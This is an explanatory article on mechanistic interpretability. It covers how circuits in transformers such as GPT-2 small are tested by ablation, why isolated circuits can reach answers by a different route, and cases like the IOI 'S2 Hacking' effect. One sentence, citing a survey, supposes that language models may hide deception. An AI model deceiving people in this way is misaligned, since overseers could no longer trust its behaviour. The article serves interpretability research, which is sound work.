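# Isolated circuits that reproduce a model's behavior by a different route than the full model

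## What does it mean to run a circuit on its own?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers propose as explanations of single behaviors, such as comparing two years or picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on its own. They overwrite the signals coming from the rest of the network and check whether the circuit still gives the network's answers. Several well-known circuits do well on this test. But overwriting also changes the signals the circuit receives, so the circuit may reach those answers differently than it does in the full network.

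### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of it that later circuit research mostly uses. They treat the vector at each token as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream after layer $i$ is therefore a running sum:

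$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \text{attn}_i + \text{mlp}_i$$

The two added terms come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head computes where to take information from by comparing a "query" vector at the current token with a "key" vector at every token up to that point, and separately computes what to copy from there. MLP layers work on one token at a time and transform what is already in the stream. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model still used in much circuit research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

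Since everything adds into one stream, a head in the tenth layer has a direct line to every part before it, not just to the ninth layer. That makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. At this level of detail GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, by the count of Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or a subset of the edges. (The nodes can also be much smaller than a head: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, build circuits out of single MLP neurons.)

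### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". "John", the name that occurs twice, is the subject, and "Mary" is the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The natural measure of success on this task is the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

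Wang and colleagues proposed that the model gets there in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that marks the name as a repeat and gives its earlier position. *Induction heads* write much the same signal, but they rely on information that earlier heads wrote at the token just after the first "John". At the last token of the prompt, *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) read this signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the *name mover heads*, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

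Two further groups are the negative name movers and the backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate might limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. Backup name movers normally do little of the copying but take over when the regular name movers are absent. Wang and colleagues found them while checking for name movers they had missed. When they knocked out all the known ones at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

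### Replacing everything else

Running 26 of GPT-2's heads on their own requires replacing the outputs of all the other parts, because the heads read from a stream to which those parts contribute. Replacing a part's output this way is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, so a head that normally writes "John" into the stream writes nothing. But later parts of the model may depend on that head's typical output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, so the stream still carries the information that a name is present, but not which name. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024)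 gives an example in which the head would write whatever it wrote for "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Resample ablation is one use of the interchange intervention, which means running a model on one input with some activations copied from another.

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, so the choice of prompts is part of the test. In every IOI prompt some name occurs twice, so averaging over IOI prompts would have left in the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the replacement input largely defines the task. If it differs from the original only by a random name, the circuit is being tested on choosing the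 right name over a random one, which is not quite the same task as producing the right name.

Researchers must also choose what to replace. Node ablation replaces a part's output for every later part that reads it, while edge ablation replaces it for only one of them. For example, a name mover could receive the substitute for a duplicate token head's output while an S-inhibition head still receives the real one. Edge ablation isolates a circuit more strictly, because real information about the prompt can then travel only along the circuit's own connections. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers running, so their test did not run the 26 heads entirely on their own. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

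### Scores for an isolated circuit

The standard summary of such a run is a faithfulness score. Mueller and colleagues write it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the measure of the behavior (here the average logit difference), $C$ the isolated circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model averages 3.5, the isolated circuit 2.9 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Then $f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$: the circuit recovers 80% of what the ablation destroyed. A score of 0 means that it recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Scores above 1 occur too, and they are no better than scores equally far below 1, since the aim is to match the model and not to beat it. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the $\varnothing$ terms. Their circuit fell 0.46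 short of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance.

Two other criteria usually go with this one. A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the behavior, so that the circuit and the full model still behave alike after researchers knock the same parts out of both. It is minimal if each part makes a real difference to the behavior, at least once certain other parts have been removed.

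Completeness is meant to catch a case that faithfulness misses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, but it is only half of the explanation. Removing it from both the isolated circuit and the full model leaves the isolated circuit with nothing, while the full model still produces the answer. Strictly, this comparison should cover every subset of the circuit, but there are far too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled some. They found no serious mismatch with random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the behavior itself.

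They also tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its average came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the published circuit's, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. Later work mostly uses a single knockout, removing the whole circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) does this on the grounds that sampling too few subsets is unreliable, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts a circuit as necessary if accuracy drops to about zero without it. For minimality, that paper reports only the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

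### Same answers, same route?

Two computations can produce the same output for every input but work differently inside. A standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two procedures that small networks might learn for it. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying the inputs together. The "Pizza" procedure finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and gets the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it, which can be done with absolute values instead.

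Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are two different procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of learned circuits, treating all the neurons behind a representation as one object, and concluded that the network designs associated with Clock and Pizza implement the same algorithm. Whether two computations count as the same therefore depends partly on how coarsely they are described. Comparing an isolated circuit with the intact model is easier than comparing two separately trained networks, because both runs use the same parts with the same weights and can be compared part by part.

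On a given input, an isolated circuit takes the same route as the full model if two conditions hold. First, each part kept in the circuit receives and sends the same signals as it does in the full model. Second, the output depends on those parts in the same way, so disturbing one of them would change the output equally in both runs. The first condition can hold without the second. In the example of the twin sub-circuits, every signal inside the isolated twin may match the full model, yet removing that twin makes the isolated run fail but not the full model.

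A component can't be expected to behave exactly the same in isolation as in the full model, because replacing anything upstream slightly changes the inputs to later components. The match has to be close enough to support the explanation's claims. A name mover head that puts 59% of its attention on "Mary" in the intact run and 57% in isolation has hardly changed. If it instead splits its attention evenly between the names in isolation and another head compensates, it has changed a great deal, even though the final logit difference could be the same in both cases.

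The formula for $f$ uses only outputs, so it would not detect this. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that an ablation keeps the circuit's structure fixed but changes the inputs to its parts, so a circuit can score well because it suits the replacement signals. A good score also does not single out one candidate. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits could reproduce the same model's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Some tests check more of the explanation. Causal scrubbing, for example, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

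The route a circuit takes matters even if the circuit only has to be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a pragmatic stance on which an explanation need only support prediction or control, but both depend on the route.

One use of a circuit is to predict the full model's behavior. If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two names and the part in which John gives something away. The full model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is a modest success, since they concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The prediction depended on the model itself following the proposed steps,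 so a circuit that reached "Mary" by other means would not have supported it. This is why Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a circuit found on one prompt format as a hypothesis to test on others.

The IOI circuit reproduces the full model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the published circuit under mean ablation and got a faithfulness score of 0.956. The circuit agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Since there are just two names to choose from, the circuit usually gave the right answer where the model had failed, which makes it a poor tool for finding out why the model failed. Part of the mismatch came from heads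 that the circuit leaves out. Restoring a selection of them, at 63 combinations of head and token position, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on the correct ones by less than half a percentage point.

The same problem arises in practice when someone edits a model. Deleting the name movers would probably do little to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, even though they are the heads that write the answer, given the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues measured. The stakes are higher for language models in real use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need mechanistic analysis most where a behavioral test can't settle the matter, as with hidden deception or a safety guarantee that must hold beyond the tested inputs. A circuit that matches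 the model only on the tested inputs, and by a different route, doesn't help with either.

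## Why does removing the rest of the network change what the kept parts do?

Removing the rest of the network can change what the kept parts do because transformers contain nonlinear steps, in which the response to one signal depends on the others. Running a circuit on its own replaces outside signals with constants, which can change how the kept parts respond to their remaining inputs. If a transformer only added and scaled its signals, this replacement would be fairly harmless, because it would shift each kept part's output by a fixed amount and leave its response to the remaining inputs unchanged.

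### A neuron crosses its threshold

The ReLU, the simplest nonlinear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. (The neurons in GPT-2 use a smoother version.) A ReLU neuron may stay at zero on every natural input because another part of the network always cancels the signal it would respond to. If an ablation overwrites the cancelling signal, the neuron starts to fire.

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, illustrates this. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A part R copies the input to two places, sending $r_1 = x$ and $r_2 = x$. A unit K and the output $y$ are then

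$$K = \text{ReLU}(x - r_1), \qquad y = r_2 + 2K$$

In the intact network, $r_1$ always equals $x$, so K is always 0 and R alone produces the output, $y = r_2 = x$. Suppose someone proposes K alone as the circuit and tests it by ablating R.

| | $y$ when $x = 0$ | $y$ when $x = 1$ | Gap between the two | Average error per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R mean-ablated | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
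| R resampled | 0.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 1 | 0.5 |
| R zeroed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under mean ablation, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 0.5. When $x$ is 0, K receives −0.5 and stays off, so $y$ is 0.5. When $x$ is 1, K receives +0.5 and fires, so $y$ is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Resampling gives the same average outputs. K fires only if $x$ is 1 and R's substitute value comes from an input of 0, so when $x$ is 1, $y$ is 2 half the time and 1 otherwise.

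The gap between the two outputs corresponds to the average logit difference in the IOI task. It is 1 in the intact network, 1 for K alone under mean ablation or resampling, and 0 when K is ablated too. K therefore gets a perfect faithfulness score, (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, even though it does nothing in the intact network.

Comparing the outputs on each input reveals the mismatch. Whichever ablation the tester picks, K alone is off by 0.5 on average, the same error as always answering 0.5. Deleting K from the intact network also reveals a problem, because $y$ still equals $x$ on both inputs. This second check can raise false alarms, though, because deleting one of two identical sub-circuits running in parallel would also leave the output unchanged.

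### The whole stream changes size

Most transformers apply LayerNorm before each layer reads the residual stream and again before the model computes its logits. LayerNorm divides the stream by a measure of its size. Because this divisor depends on everything in the stream, removing one part's output changes the scale of every other part's output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final logits. The score of the correct next token changes by

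$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that score. If the divisor stayed the same, the formula would reduce to $\Delta DE$. But ablations usually shrink the stream, probably because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of it. The remaining contributions then all grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it and the divisor falls by enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the loss.

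Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, had the largest direct effect. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. Their rough estimate is that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They suggest freezing the divisor at its normal value during an ablation, which deals with this cause but not the others.

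Removing LayerNorm confirms that it makes each part's effect depend on the other parts. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without it, removing one LayerNorm at a time. The error in estimating each part's direct effect from its output fell from 50% to 0%. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to swapping activations between inputs, did not become more accurate, which suggests that other nonlinear steps cause more of its error.

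### Attention moves to another token

An attention head turns its query-key scores into weights that add up to 1, so more attention on one token means less on the rest. Suppose a head attends only to two names, and "Mary" scores 2 points higher than "John". "Mary" then gets 88% of the attention. If half of that lead came from a part of the network that the ablation replaced, "Mary" gets only 73%, and the head copies more than twice as much of "John" as before, even though the head itself hasn't changed.

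In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads only where it enters the queries of the name movers. The name movers' attention moved from "Mary" toward the first "John". The S-inhibition heads are part of the circuit, but a query depends on everything that earlier parts of the model have written at that token, so removing an excluded head that contributes to the query can shift attention in the same way.

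### Real and replaced signals contradict each other

An isolated circuit receives many substitute signals at once, mixed with real ones. Each signal may be normal by itself even when the combination is impossible. In the network above, $x = 1$ and $r_1 = 0$ both occur on natural inputs but never together, and their combination is what makes K fire under resampling. Researchers call such internal states off-distribution. Rushing and Nanda point out that the model was never trained to respond sensibly to them.

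Wang and colleagues deliberately created a conflict of this kind between the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the repeated name and its earlier position. They inverted one signal and kept the other, and found that both affect the name movers but position matters more. An ablation that replaces the source of only one signal could create the same conflict by accident.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that ablating a component can damage a model's predictions. "Deletion" removes information that the model needed. "Spoofing" inserts wrong information, which either makes the input look like a different one or contradicts the signals that remain. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that keeps the model's predictions closest to normal. Any extra damage from another replacement that carries no information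 about the input must then come from spoofing. On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP layer, this optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from the standard ablations on this task was therefore due to spoofing.

Even replacing the removed units with the best constants doesn't guarantee that the circuit follows the full model's route. In the invented network, the best constants for R are $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = 0$. With these, K alone outputs exactly 0 when $x$ is 0 and 1 when $x$ is 1. The input-by-input comparison then shows no error, although K never fires in the intact network.

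### Other parts make up for the loss

Sometimes the remaining parts compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known example is the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing these backups together with the three name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also removed the name movers while holding the heads their method had identified as backups at their normal outputs. Performance then fell sharply, so the change in those heads had been keeping the answer right. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents compensation between layers even in models trained without dropout, the practice of disabling random parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. Backups are also hard to spot beforehand. Gong and colleagues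 prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any measurement that tests one part at a time in the intact model. K is a backup of this kind, since it does nothing until R is removed.

Many apparent backups may not be dormant at all. Rushing and Nanda describe a case in which an early part adds 1 point to a token's score and a later part, reacting to it, takes 0.7 away. Removing the early part removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by only 0.3. It looks as if something has stepped in to help, but the later part has only stopped opposing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect. They then varied the signal of these neurons by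 degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The contributions changed steadily, whereas a backup that switches on would show a flat line and then a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons in proportion to their signal. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the method could test in GPT-2 small fitted the same pattern, all as counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well, though the pattern fails when the signal goes far beyond its natural range.

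In this experiment, LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. That doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped signals instead of deleting them, and swapping a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

The compensation also need not come through a direct connection. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M in which researchers removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew as they removed more heads. But when they cut only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, those backup heads did not compensate. Checking which excluded parts feed directly into a circuit is therefore not enough.

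### Interaction effects

All these causes have something in common: the effect of one part depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this into a quantity that researchers can measure. Take a clean prompt $a$, a counterfactual prompt $a'$ and a component $M$. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output when the model runs on $a$ but $M$'s activation comes from $a'$. There are two natural ways to measure what $M$ contributes:

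$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what the clean run loses when $M$'s normal signal is absent. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what the counterfactual run gains when $M$'s clean signal is present. If effects simply added up, the two would be equal. In general they differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

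The invented network shows how large this term can be. Let $M$ be R, with $x = 1$ as the clean input and $x = 0$ as the counterfactual. Putting R's clean signal into the $x = 0$ run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. Removing that signal from the $x = 1$ run also raises the output, from 1 to 2, because K starts to fire, so the NIE is −1 and the interaction is −2. The usual way of patching R would suggest that it lowers the output, even though R produces all of the network's output.

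Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound on the interaction for smooth models, which include GPT-2:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in $M$'s output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses $M$ through the residual stream. The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$, the rest of the model, over the region that the four runs span. The interaction is zero if $\delta_M$ or $\delta_B$ is zero, or if $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) over that region.

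Their measurements agree with this. When they gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their clean values to their counterfactual ones, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The choice of counterfactual also matters. When it only swapped the two names, NIE and PIE ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost alike, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. By contrast, interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. Success on such benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how a method performs on models that learned from data.

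For single heads of the IOI circuit, the interaction is often larger than the effect itself:

| Head in GPT-2 small | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 7, head 9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
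| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Adding a head's signal to the counterfactual run and removing the head from the intact model can give different results, so neither measurement alone establishes the head's role. Head 9 in layer 9 contributes more than any other head when its signal is added to the counterfactual run, but removing it from the intact model has little effect. Removing head 6 in the same layer even improves the model's performance slightly. The induction head is important in the clean run, but its output is nearly useless in the counterfactual run, where the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy.

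Isolating a circuit means patching every component outside it at once, which brings in further interactions between the patched components. For a patched set $P$, with $Y(P)$ as the resulting output and $Y(\varnothing)$ as the intact one, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(P) = \sum_{M \in P} \text{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M \in P} \text{INT}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq P,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

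where xINT is the interaction within each pair or larger group $T$. If $P$ is everything outside the circuit, the left side is the shortfall that a faithfulness score measures. The terms on the right can have opposite signs, so a shortfall near zero doesn't mean that they are small. They may have cancelled.

The IOI circuit interacts strongly with the heads around it. Resampling its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but resampling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Resampling just the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been resampled. The outside heads therefore push the output toward the right name when the circuit is running and toward the wrong one when it isn't. These figures measure only the final output, so they don't show which steps inside the circuit change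 when it runs alone.

The same analysis only partly supports the earlier account of the backup name movers. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so in this test they acted more like ordinary contributors than backups. Gong and colleagues removed heads by zeroing them, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Other backups did change when the name movers were removed. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of head 2 in layer 11 went from −0.36 to +0.24. The layer 11 head works against the right answer in the full model, but in a circuit without the name movers it could count as part of the explanation for that answer.

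## Is there a documented circuit that gets the right answer by another route?

Yes, the IOI circuit does this. On prompts that repeat both names, it picks the right one by a wider margin than GPT-2 small does, because the ablation removes information about one of the two repetitions. A newer circuit for in-context learning also outscores the model it came from, though the evidence that it takes a different route is less direct.

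### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small errs more often when a prompt repeats both names. Nainani and colleagues ran the published 26-head circuit on two kinds of such prompts. In DoubleIO prompts, such as "John and Mary went to the park. Mary felt happy. John gave a flower to", the indirect object ("Mary") occurs twice, and in TripleIO prompts it occurs three times. The researchers used mean ablation and measured faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's.

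| | Base prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, isolated circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit divided by model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Following the three proposed steps exactly would eliminate both names and leave no preference for "Mary". The full model and the circuit both still prefer "Mary", but the extra repetitions weaken the model's preference much more. The full model loses 39% of its logit difference on DoubleIO and 65% on TripleIO. The circuit loses 13% on DoubleIO and does slightly better on TripleIO than on the base prompts. The circuit therefore handles repeated names much better than GPT-2 small, the model it is supposed to explain.

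### How the ablation hides the second "Mary"

The published circuit specifies which heads to keep and at which tokens. It keeps the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect repeated names, only at the second "John". That was reasonable for the base prompts, where nothing else repeats.

In the full model, these detectors mark both the second "John" and the second "Mary" in a DoubleIO prompt as repeats. The four S-inhibition heads at the end of the prompt can then read from both marked names. Three of them (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head) still attend mainly to the second "John", but 8.6 splits its attention between the two names. Some of the signal that reaches the name movers therefore counts against "Mary", which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer.

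In the isolated circuit, mean ablation cuts every path for the detectors' signal except the one from the second "John". The second "Mary" now carries an average signal that doesn't mark it as a repeated name. Head 8.6 no longer splits its attention, and the S-inhibition heads can only suppress "John", which happens to be the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the usual shorthand for the second occurrence of the subject.

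The ablation in effect turns the hard prompt back into an easy one, which would explain why the circuit's logit difference stays close to its base value of 3.119 no matter how often "Mary" occurs.

Two diagnostics support this account. The confidence ratio compares a head's attention to the repeated subject with its attention to the repeated indirect object in a single run. The other diagnostic divides a head's attention in the isolated circuit by its attention in the full model, so a value of 1 means that isolation did not change it. The confidence ratio isn't enough by itself, because heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 also favor the subject in the full model. Head 8.6 shows that the circuit works differently from the full model, because its preference for the subject depends on the ablation. Nainani and colleagues also trace the effect through the detectors that feed the S-inhibition heads, including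 duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9.

In their own test with a repeated "Mary", Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the full model's S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They left this unexplained because the pattern occurs neither in the base prompts nor in the three-name prompts they averaged over. It is also unclear why three of the heads still prefer "John" when both names carry the mark. The isolated circuit doesn't help explain this preference, because only one name carries the mark there.

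### The same heads with different signals

Nainani and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that GPT-2 small reuses the IOI circuit on the new prompts. They looked for circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts and found all 26 heads again, with additional input paths from the second and third "Mary". These new circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.765 and 0.778.

This reuse is compatible with S2 Hacking, because reuse concerns which heads take part and S2 Hacking concerns which signals reach them. The same 26 heads can receive two signals in the full model and only one in the isolated circuit. The published circuit's heads carry over to the new prompts, but its set of connections doesn't, because it lacks the ones that make these prompts hard. The evidence for reuse comes from the new circuits, not from the published circuit's high scores on the variants, which the ablation produced.

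The new circuits also provide a causal check on the explanation. Restoring the missing paths removes the surplus, as expected if their absence caused it. By these scores, the new circuits' logit differences are about 1.62 on DoubleIO and 0.95 on TripleIO, so they decline as the full model's do. But they don't match the full model especially closely. On TripleIO the gap shrinks from 1.95 to 0.27, while on DoubleIO it only goes from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low.

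The isolated circuit's route partly matches the full model's. Most of the S-inhibition heads favor the same name in both runs, and the name movers still copy what they attend to. The runs differ in the information about one of the names, the attention of at least one head that depends on that information, and the size of the result. These differences are enough to mislead someone about how the model deals with two repeated names, which is what these prompts test.

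### Does it happen on ordinary prompts?

Nainani and colleagues report S2 Hacking only on the variants. The base prompts contain no second "Mary", so the paths that the circuit lacks carry no relevant information there, and cutting them does little harm. The good base score of 0.895 therefore isn't evidence that those paths don't matter. But the results on the variants don't show that the circuit takes a wrong route on the prompts it was built for.

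The circuit's match with the full model on ordinary prompts seems less solid than the average suggests. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit by its edges and at its specified tokens, which is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues proposed. On base prompts, the median logit difference was then well over 100% of the full model's. S2 Hacking can't be the cause, and they don't identify another. Even when tested by nodes, as in the original kind of test, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

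In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and looked for the pairs on which the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. Many of the worst prompts were ordinary sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in normal contexts and become active when the object is romantic. Their test was harsher than the original one, because the replacement prompt could have a different object and place as well as different names. A circuit for GPT-2 small that completes the second year in phrases like "from 1741 to 17" did better. Its worst case was 5.31, and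 its top prediction agreed with the model's even in its ten worst cases.

In all of these cases, the circuit and the model give different outputs, rather than reaching the same output by different routes. Agreement on a single prompt is also weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that the circuit's function may coincide with the model's only at that prompt. For example, the IOI circuit and GPT-2 small give similar outputs on base prompts but different ones when "Mary" occurs again.

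### A circuit that outscores its model

Gao and Gao (2026) describe a more recent case in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Their prompts list sentences of two kinds, such as ones about animals and ones about food, each followed by an arbitrary label like "foo" or "bar". The last sentence has no label, and the model must supply it. Gao and Gao studied three open models and worked out the circuit in most detail for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

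In this account, the model stores the kind of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads look up the labels whose sentences match the new one, and later heads turn the result into a prediction. Another group, the "brakes", makes the model less likely to predict the most recent label in the prompt.

To test the circuit, they kept the named heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from another prompt. They scored each run by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. An early version with 79 heads fell short of the full model, but the final version with 189 heads went far beyond it:

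| Average margin in Qwen3-4B | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Labels like "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 heads alone | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 heads alone | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random heads, as many as the 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The 189 heads gain 0.89 and 1.26 over the full model. The corresponding circuit in SmolLM3-3B gains 0.87 and 1.01, and the one in Llama-3.2-3B gains 0.03 and 0.75. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers where retrieval happens.

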